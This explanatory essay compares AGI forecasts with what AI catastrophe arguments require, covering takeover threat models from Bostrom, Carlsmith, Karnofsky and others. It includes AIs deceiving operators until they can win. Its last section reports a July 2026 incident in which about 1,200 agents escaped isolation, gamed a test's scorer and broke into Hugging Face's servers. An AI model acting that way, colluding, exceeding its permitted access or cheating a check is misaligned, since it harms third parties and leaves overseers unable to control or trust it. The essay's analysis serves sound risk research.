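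None of these dates is for superintelligence, which Grace and colleagues asked about separately. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Combined with the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, these medians imply at least about a 5% chance of superintelligence by 2049 and 30% by 2077. This estimate is rough because it mixes answers from different people, but it is very different from a 50% chance by 2047.

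### A vote among experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its AGI question, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), concerns a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 standards.
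- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is more demanding than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" because it covers every office occupation, but less demanding because it leaves out physical work. Fixing the standard at 2025 also keeps the list of valuable work from changing as machines take over parts of it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

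The median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that the summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, the implied chance by 2050 is half that, or about 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The event being forecast is also a majority opinion, which could form years after the system exists or, if the panel is too easily impressed, before it does. The Forecasting Research Institute has already revised *Introducing LEAP* and the report behind it, after readers found an error in how the post handled predictions about what panellists would conclude. The 2026 post has a smaller inconsistency. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is noticeably harder than beating the 90th percentile, as the main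 text requires.

### The targets of two influential models

Some forecasts come from models of computing power rather than from surveys. The most influential was Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" model, developed for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimated when there would be enough computing power to match an anchor, typically the amount of computation the human brain is thought to perform. It forecast transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, with a median of around 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved her own dates earlier.

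Sarma and colleagues describe that result as a "median AGI arrival", which drops the distinction Karnofsky made by introducing the term "transformative AI". The brain anchor adds to the confusion, because comparing machines with brains makes the model sound like a forecast of a machine with a human-like mind. The model estimated when computing power would reach a level that might make a transition in society possible.

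In his 2023 model, Tom Davidson instead estimated how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to substantially superhuman AI, given that AI systems would speed up AI research along the way. He treated these as two separate events, which a single date for "AGI" would merge. The model's main output is a length of time, so it can't replace a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

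### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasts into three stages. A capability exists when some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use it in widespread products or at work. Transformation begins when the capability measurably affects things like productivity, employment or national security.

These stages can be far apart. Productivity across US manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

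Most AI researchers who make forecasts predict capabilities. The AI Futures Project, for instance, forecasts an "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as an AI that the leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep using. A system with dangerous abilities could cause harm before the later stages, from inside the company that built it and before it affects employment statistics.

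Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI, but not all of it. People with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. The paper gives a convincing example of a scientific milestone that people can forecast without defining intelligence. In 2025, experts were asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of hard mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them gave a probability of about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

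*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. This gap probably reflects more than different definitions. The median expert gave AI only a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A superintelligence could presumably do that easily, so someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 disagrees with the panel about how fast AI will progress.

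Grouping forecasters under one heading can hide differences in what they mean by AGI. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks how several people's AGI dates have changed, defining AGI as the point when most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans. It admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. A tracker like this is more useful for seeing whether each person's date is getting closer than for comparing different people's dates.

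HLMI is the dated event that comes closest to the strategic sense of AGI. "Every task" includes breaking into computer networks and planning military campaigns, so machines that met the definition would have much of the skill that a takeover requires. But they could meet it without being a single system, being deployed, or pursuing goals of their own. People opposing them could also have equally capable machines.

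| Forecast | Event | Date | Does the event imply power to take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes tests of conversation, common sense, school maths and a video game | September 2027 | No |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system fools hostile judges, assembles a model car, and passes exam and programming tests | November 2030 | No |
| Metaculus, superintelligence | The first superintelligent AI | 28 months after weakly general AI | Possibly, depending on its abilities and what it controls |
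| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | Much of the skill, but not the goals or resources |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 | Much of the skill, but not the goals or resources |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | No |
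| Cotra's 2020 model | Transformative AI | Around 2050 | No, since the transformation could be purely economic |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Progress from human-level to substantially superhuman AI | A length of time, not a date | Possibly, at the superhuman end |

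## What the AI must be able to do in arguments for catastrophe

Most arguments for catastrophe describe an AI that could cause one and give reasons to expect that it would, without predicting when. To compare such an argument with a forecast of AGI, it helps to identify what the AI must be able to do, how widely people must be using it, and what goals, if any, it must have. Some arguments require an AI that could defeat the whole world, while others require only software that is more cost-effective than a human employee, even if it doesn't seek power.

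### World domination

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity to the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines became far more intelligent than people, our fate would depend on them in the same way. Our one advantage over the gorillas is that we get to make the first move, since we build the machine. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. An AI becomes superintelligent, perhaps by improving its own design.
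2. Its lead gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination.
3. Its final goals may have nothing to do with human welfare, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal.
4. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without people who can interfere, so the AI has a reason to use its advantage against us.

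Philosophers call the idea behind the fourth step instrumental convergence.

Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on the world as well as on the AI. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, the same AI might be able to dominate a world with poor computer security but not one where equally capable AIs guard the important networks. No test of the AI alone could therefore show whether it had such an advantage.

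An AI could also cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. Suppose an AI released a virus that killed everyone, then stopped working because nobody was left to run the power stations. Humanity would be extinct even though the AI never had a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom's argument requires very little deployment. Nobody has to sell the AI or put it to work, as long as it can get out of the laboratory or persuade someone to help it. The AI must also have goals that conflict with ours and act on them.

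The comparison with gorillas is suggestive, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out some of its limits. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of the process that produces an AI.

The book's argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. Bostrom wrote that a breakthrough seemed somewhat likely this century, but that nobody could predict with any precision when it would happen. Anyone who uses a forecast about office work to date his scenario is adding a date that the book does not give.

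### Anything smarter than us

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. They describe superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the book's companion website, they call their definitions "very rough" and say they mostly use "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably.

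*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides intelligence into two kinds of work. Prediction is anticipating what will happen, as the stock market does with tomorrow's share prices. Steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome, as the chess program Stockfish does when it forces checkmate.

AIs that predict well will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, but AIs that are good at achieving goals can have opposing goals, like two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war. More training therefore makes an AI's predictions more accurate without automatically improving its goals, and developers have no simple score for how closely those goals match what they want. This is a good reason not to assume that a very intelligent AI will be benevolent. By itself, it doesn't show that the AI's goals will be deadly, since developers do have some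 influence over them. The book's case for that depends on its further arguments about training.

Other people with similar views use stronger definitions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that there is no standard definition. He defines it as an AI that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined.

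These differences affect how much the argument has to prove. If superintelligence includes military superiority by definition, a superintelligence could defeat us by definition too, and the hard question is whether anyone will build one. If it only means being better than each individual human, the argument must also show that a superintelligence could defeat humanity as a whole, because even the most capable human could not hold off everyone else.

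MIRI's argument also includes the explicit premise that systems with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Its evidence includes board games and protein structure prediction, where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before surpassing them. These examples are limited evidence of how fast AI would improve in other areas, because a program can practise by playing millions of games of Go against itself, but it can't practise on millions of real elections or clinical trials.

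Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive, and they don't know whether current progress will peter out first. Their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, so it could be true even if nobody builds such a system for a century. A harmless one built next year would make it false.

### An argument with its own date

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy. Unlike Bostrom or Yudkowsky and Soares, he gives a probability that the AI he is worried about will be feasible by a particular year. He doesn't require it to be AGI, a word that he says people sometimes use to mean just "you know, the big AI thing". He requires three properties instead:

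- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. For example, it could work out what would happen if someone tried to switch it off about as well as a human could.

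The Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but it isn't the kind of AI these arguments require, because it models only the game board. A chatbot that writes a brilliant business plan on request doesn't qualify either if it isn't choosing the plan to advance some objective. Many smaller systems working together can qualify, and the system doesn't have to learn on the job or rewrite its own code. It may also be very bad at some jobs, such as accountancy, so it could arrive before any AI that meets the economic definition of AGI.

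Carlsmith then sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the premises above it are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true. The last column shows the running product.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
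| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
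| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise covers the large step from a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the end of human control. In the sixth premise, "existential catastrophe" means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, and might include a future in which people survive but never again make important decisions.

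The table also shows that knowing when the AI will arrive would resolve little of the uncertainty about catastrophe. If someone became certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, the total would rise only from about 5% to about 8%. In practice the other numbers would probably change too. If such systems arrived in 2030, people would have had less time to learn to control them, and there would be forty years left before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

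In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Neither figure is precise. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that splitting an argument into many steps might lower the estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) again gave about 5%, but this was a weak check because he was already used to his original numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that his own numbers for the six premises gave 3%, or about 4% after he reconsidered one of them. Soares, who also commented on the report, expected significantly faster AI progress than Carlsmith did.

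Even Carlsmith's argument draws on forecasts that are not about systems with his three properties. Before giving his 65%, he lists Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, Metaculus forecasts and the surveys about machines that can do every task. But he presents 65% as his own judgement and invites readers who expect something different, or prefer another milestone, to put in their own number. Readers can therefore see where the forecasts enter the argument and change that premise without changing the rest.

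### How much power an AI would have to want

All of these arguments require an AI that seeks power, and a lot of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that their defenders have not shown this. He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
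- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the third claim is strong enough for the argument. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks control of the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

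For the same reason, an argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI's goals will be flawed enough for it to accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to achieve them. An AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea has a slightly flawed goal, but nobody needs to fear it.

Thorstad also gives evidence that language models are less literal-minded than the machines in the older examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and explained why doing so would be wrong.

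That answer shows that the model understands the moral objection. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do, and Thorstad acknowledges that an AI planning to disempower people probably wouldn't tell us. But he is right that the third claim needs its own support, and the definitions behind the main AGI forecasts don't provide it.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI trying to take it. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run them.

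People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee, for example, because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have money mainly because other people want their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those people want.

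Governments could change in a similar way. A state that gets its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. People could try to vote for protection, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians. Anyone who refused to hand decisions to AI would tend to lose out to competitors who handed them over.

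This argument requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role, including management and government, and that people use nearly everywhere. It doesn't require superintelligence, a sudden jump in ability or a secret plan. It therefore depends mainly on deployment, which hardly matters in Bostrom's argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, and lists the competence involved as "variable".

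*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The criticism is fair, and it applies more strongly to these accounts than to those of a sudden takeover, because a war, a chip shortage or a change of government is more likely to stop a process that takes decades than one that takes a week.

Arguments may also differ in the outcome they call a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme version in which people can no longer afford food or land, and a milder one in which they live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while AI makes the important decisions. They count even the milder version as an enormous loss of human potential. Someone whose main fear is extinction might not call it a catastrophe, so two people can mean different things by "catastrophe" even when they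 are clear about what they mean by "AGI".

Deliberate misuse is another route to catastrophe, and the usual examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks. Carlsmith leaves it out of his estimate, which covers only AI systems that seek power themselves. In a misuse argument the motive comes from a person, so the AI needs no goals of its own. It may not need to be general either, since a program that could only design dangerous viruses might be enough.

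How capable the AI must be depends on who is using it. An expert virologist might need help with only one step, which a fairly modest program could supply, while someone who has never worked in a laboratory would need help with everything from buying equipment to keeping the virus alive. Wide deployment makes no difference if none of the users is malicious, and one stolen copy could be enough for an attack. But most attacks would fall far short of ending civilisation, so an argument about extinction has to show more than that AI could help someone kill a great many people.

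### Why there is no single threshold

The strategic sense of AGI has several different meanings in these arguments, so it makes little sense to ask which systems have reached "the dangerous level of AGI". A program that designs viruses might be enough for a misuse argument, even if it couldn't run a shop. A huge workforce of obedient AI employees could bring about gradual disempowerment without breaking any rules. Bostrom's argument is about a hostile superintelligence, which might still be locked in a laboratory and have had no effect on the economy.

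Even within one argument, the required level of capability can vary. Many copies of a human-level system might manage what one copy could not, and whether an ability leads to power depends on who is defending against it. Carlsmith doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for the danger.

Critics often object that arguments about superintelligence rely on an undefined, godlike actor. If the AI can do anything the story requires, it wins by assumption, and the argument provides no evidence about machines that someone might build.

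In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this objection. They can't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish, because that would require playing as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They think we can similarly expect a superintelligence to achieve its goals even if we don't know how it will do so.

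This works for chess because both sides start with the same pieces and Stockfish has a long record of winning. Without most of its pieces, Stockfish would lose to a decent amateur. An AI on a few servers that people own and can unplug might start in a similarly bad position. So the comparison makes it reasonable to expect surprises from a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence can make up for any disadvantage.

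A better reply is that a level of ability can be sufficient for catastrophe without being the minimum. Arguing that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe doesn't imply that weaker AI would be safe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes superintelligence on its companion website as "plausibly overkill" for human extinction, and the book's takeover story begins with AIs that are only slightly smarter than people.

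Carlsmith deliberately sets his standard low and accepts that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even together. The level at which AI becomes dangerous may therefore be somewhere between his standard and Bostrom's.

If superintelligence is more than enough, some weaker AI may also be enough, but the reply doesn't establish how much weaker. Someone who expects a takeover by AI that can do office work can't say superintelligence is unnecessary while relying on an argument that assumes the AI has a superintelligence's powers.

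The table compares each argument with the forecast targets from surveys and prediction platforms. None of the matches is exact.

| Argument | Capability | Deployment | Motivation | Closest forecast target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Enough to dominate the world | Very little | Goals that conflict with ours | Metaculus's question on superintelligence, which doesn't ask about its lead over rivals |
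| Yudkowsky and Soares | Better than every human at almost every mental task, and possibly less | Very little | Goals that conflict with ours | HLMI on the book's wording; AI vastly better than humans at all professions on MIRI's |
| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Enough for some systems to seek power in the world | Plans that include seeking power against human wishes | HLMI, which is close to his own preferred precise threshold but more than he requires |
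| Kulveit and colleagues | Competitive with people in almost every role | Nearly everywhere | None beyond doing the work | Full automation of labour, which leaves out adoption |
| Misuse | Enough to supply what an attacker lacks | One malicious user with access | None, since the attacker has the motive | None of the AGI forecasts |

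## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, a collective superintelligence consists of a huge number of minds working together, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than any person. An argument that AI will be superintelligent in one of these ways does not by itself show anything about the other two.

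### What each form can do

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence* describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a copy of a human brain running as software on fast hardware. Such a copy running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, according to a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

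Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a similar figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on their book's companion website. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If an AI needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They say the thousand is not a prediction of how many operations simulating a neuron would take, so the argument makes such speeds plausible but doesn't show that any particular AI will reach them.

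The rest of the world would still run at its normal speed, so a twelve-hour experiment would feel like nearly fourteen years to a mind running at ten thousand times human speed.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is good at work that its members can split into parts and do at the same time. Companies are good at this too, and *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. A collective does worse when each step depends on the one before, or when its members must spend much of their time talking to one another. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a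 bit sooner than one.

This form also has a higher bar than the other two. Bostrom compares those with a single human mind, but a collective superintelligence must be a system whose performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (*Collective superintelligence*). If it only had to outperform one person, Walmart and South Korea would probably both qualify.

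A quality superintelligence, as defined in *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. A chimpanzee, for example, presumably couldn't do algebra even if it had an extra thousand years to learn.

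Speed alone might not be enough to match a quality superintelligence. A person with unlimited time and paper could work through any computer program by hand, including the program of a quality superintelligence. But the person would first need to have that program, and finding it might take the kind of intelligence that people lack.

A quality superintelligence has limits too. A single copy working at human speed might design an excellent cancer drug, but it couldn't treat every patient, and it would still have to wait for clinical trials.

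Bostrom thinks each form could in time produce the others. For example, a large enough group of fast human-level researchers might invent a quality superintelligence, which might then design faster hardware and run many copies of itself. The three forms differ in "direct reach", the problems a system can solve as it stands, but he thinks they have the same "indirect reach", the problems it could solve after building whatever it needed.

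This is plausible, but "in time" could mean a month or half a century. AI research needs experiments that use a lot of computing power, and the fast researchers would use some of that power to think. Anyone who uses the conversion to predict a date therefore has to estimate how long it would take.

### Hours of work and time spent waiting

Suppose a company runs a million copies of a human-level AI, each at ten times human speed. The copies don't sleep, so they work all 168 hours of the week, while a human employee works 40.

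1,000,000 × 10 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42,000,000

The copies work as many hours as 42 million human workers, the workforce of a fairly large country, even though the AI is no better at any task than the people it replaces.

But 42 million workers can't finish a project 42 million times as fast. Take a project that takes people ten years, two of which they spend waiting for physical steps such as building equipment or growing cells. An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the other eight years to 0.8, so the project takes 2.8 years. It has sped up about 3.6 times. In general, if *w* is the share of the original time that goes on waiting and *s* is the speed-up of everything else, then the whole project speeds up by:

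1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 99 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If a fifth of the work is waiting, thinking a thousand times faster instead of ten times faster only raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 5 times. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide to the next chapter, includes a similar objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, that slower processes would soon hold up faster thought.

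This calculation treats the waiting time as fixed, but clever researchers might shorten it by running several experiments at once or replacing some of them with simulations. If they halved the two years of waiting, the project would take 1.8 years, which is 5.6 times as fast as before. Some delays can't be shortened, however, such as the ten years a drug company must wait to see what a medicine does to people over that time.

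### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than we are. He takes the usual argument about vastly superior minds seriously, but his own argument doesn't depend on it. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer could do.

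Developers use far more computing power to train an AI than to run one copy of it, so once they have trained it, they can run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates how many by adapting figures from Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report, for an AI that arrives around 2036:

- Training the AI takes 10^30 calculations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second.
- The computing power used for training could therefore run a single copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

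It could equally run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that this is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions of them.

The figure of 300 million is rough. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that assumption to match hers would reduce the figure to about 30 million copies. He says that using all her central assumptions would give more than 300 million, because training would also take more computing power. His argument holds even with 30 million copies, since that is still a very large number of skilled workers.

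Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, leaving the reasons for later posts. Under this assumption, the AIs of rival companies and governments wouldn't offer much protection, because they would join in. Shutting the AIs down might not work either. They could recruit people to rent servers for them, or make their employer's server farm appear to be doing its normal work. They might also behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as revolutionaries often do.

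The argument depends mostly on coordination. Hundreds of millions of people live under governments they would like to be rid of, and most of those governments survive, partly because opponents struggle to find one another and agree on a plan in secret. Copies of one AI might agree more easily, but that depends on their motives and communications, which the calculation doesn't cover.

Someone who forecasts human-level AI may also not be forecasting Karnofsky's population of copies. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, for instance, allows a system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Hardly anyone would run 300 million copies of a system that expensive until its price fell.

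### A country of geniuses and a patchwork of specialists

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a system that combines speed, numbers and quality. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its developers could run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

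A million copies running at ten times human speed are again equivalent to 42 million workers, but now all of them are geniuses. The quality of their thinking is around the top of the human range or a little above it, so their advantage over people is still much smaller than people's advantage over chimpanzees.

Amodei predicts that such AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He doesn't conclude that science would go millions of times faster, because the AI would still have to wait for experiments, among other things. By the formula above, even a tenfold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up no more than 10% of the original time. That seems optimistic for biology, unless the AI also finds ways to avoid much of the waiting, as Amodei expects it to do eventually.

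In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei repeats the definition and says this is the level of AI that gives him civilisational concerns. Fortune (2026) reported his view that it could arrive within one to two years and might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. He isn't equivocating, because the date and the danger concern the same system. But the parts of his definition might not arrive together. For example, if a Nobel-level AI were so expensive that its owner could run only a thousand copies, there would be far fewer of them than people in a country.

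The members of the collective could also be much less capable than Amodei's geniuses. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task that people can routinely do. In their example, an agent that can't produce a financial report alone asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results.

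It might be hard to tell when a patchwork AGI had arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of mental work to count as general. The network might acquire this ability gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better way of assigning tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) supports the second possibility with a mathematical model in which better coordination alone pushes a group across the threshold. Tests of single agents would miss the change because no single agent has changed. The model can't show that real networks of agents are close to such a threshold.

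Patchwork AGI would still only be AGI. It gains breadth by combining agents with different skills, whereas Karnofsky's AIs get more hours of work done by adding copies with the same skills. A patchwork can fill a gap only if some member has the missing skill. If no agent can judge a business plan, for example, passing the plan around won't help. Tomašev and colleagues also count a network in which people do some narrow tasks as patchwork AGI, but only in a weaker sense.

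### From numbers to genius

An argument can easily start with speed and numbers and end with feats that need quality. For example, someone might say that AI will soon run as millions of copies that think a thousand times faster than us, so within weeks it will invent weapons that no human could have imagined. The premise could be true and the conclusion false, since a million fast copies of an ordinary engineer might only produce a lot of ordinary engineering. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related criticism, that Bostrom's book uses three different conceptions of intelligence.

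The step is sound when the feat doesn't need superhuman quality. Large human organisations have built nuclear weapons, sequenced the human genome and written operating systems. A big enough group of human-level AIs could presumably do comparable things if it had the materials and the time for any physical steps. Much of what Karnofsky's AIs do is of this kind, including making money, hacking and designing weapons. Disabling most of the world's military equipment is a harder case, because no human organisation has done anything like it.

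Many attempts can also make up for a lack of brilliance when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with many mathematical proofs. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of finding the key idea, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. But copies of one model aren't independent. If they all have the same blind spot, their chance of success may be zero however many try.

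A third way to justify the step is to argue that the fast or numerous AIs would build a quality superintelligence, as Bostrom suggests. The argument is legitimate, but it adds a premise about how AI research works, and the arrival of quality superintelligence has to be less certain and later than that of the AIs that do the research.

The history of science gives some reason to doubt that adding more people is an efficient way to produce genius-level work. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz says that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. He blames the way science is organised, because researchers can't read or even notice most of each other's work. Others reply that the easy discoveries have already been made. One physicist says this happened quickly with graphene,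 a sheet of carbon one atom thick, where each publishable experiment was much harder than the last.

Goetz was summarising his own unpublished counts, and what qualifies as an important advance is debatable. The two explanations also have different implications for AI. If organisation is the problem, AIs might avoid much of it because they can exchange information very quickly and may need fewer layers of management, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, but if the remaining discoveries are harder, they will be harder for AIs too.

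### What 1,200 agents did to Hugging Face

An unplanned demonstration of collective capability occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its servers.

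Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

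The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and those that accepted them often passed parts on to others. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

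This is good evidence that a group of agents can do more than its members can individually, and it makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more credible. Over 90% of the agents that had been communicating for some hours before the attack quickly joined it, though nobody had told them to cooperate. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but were generally inclined to help their "peers".

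But the group was not a patchwork AGI by Tomašev and colleagues' standard, because it showed its collective ability in only one kind of work and over only a few days. It also did nothing that obviously needed quality superintelligence, since human hackers break into companies too. Wijk and colleagues found duplicated work and conflicts among the agents, and could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents, so the finer details are uncertain.

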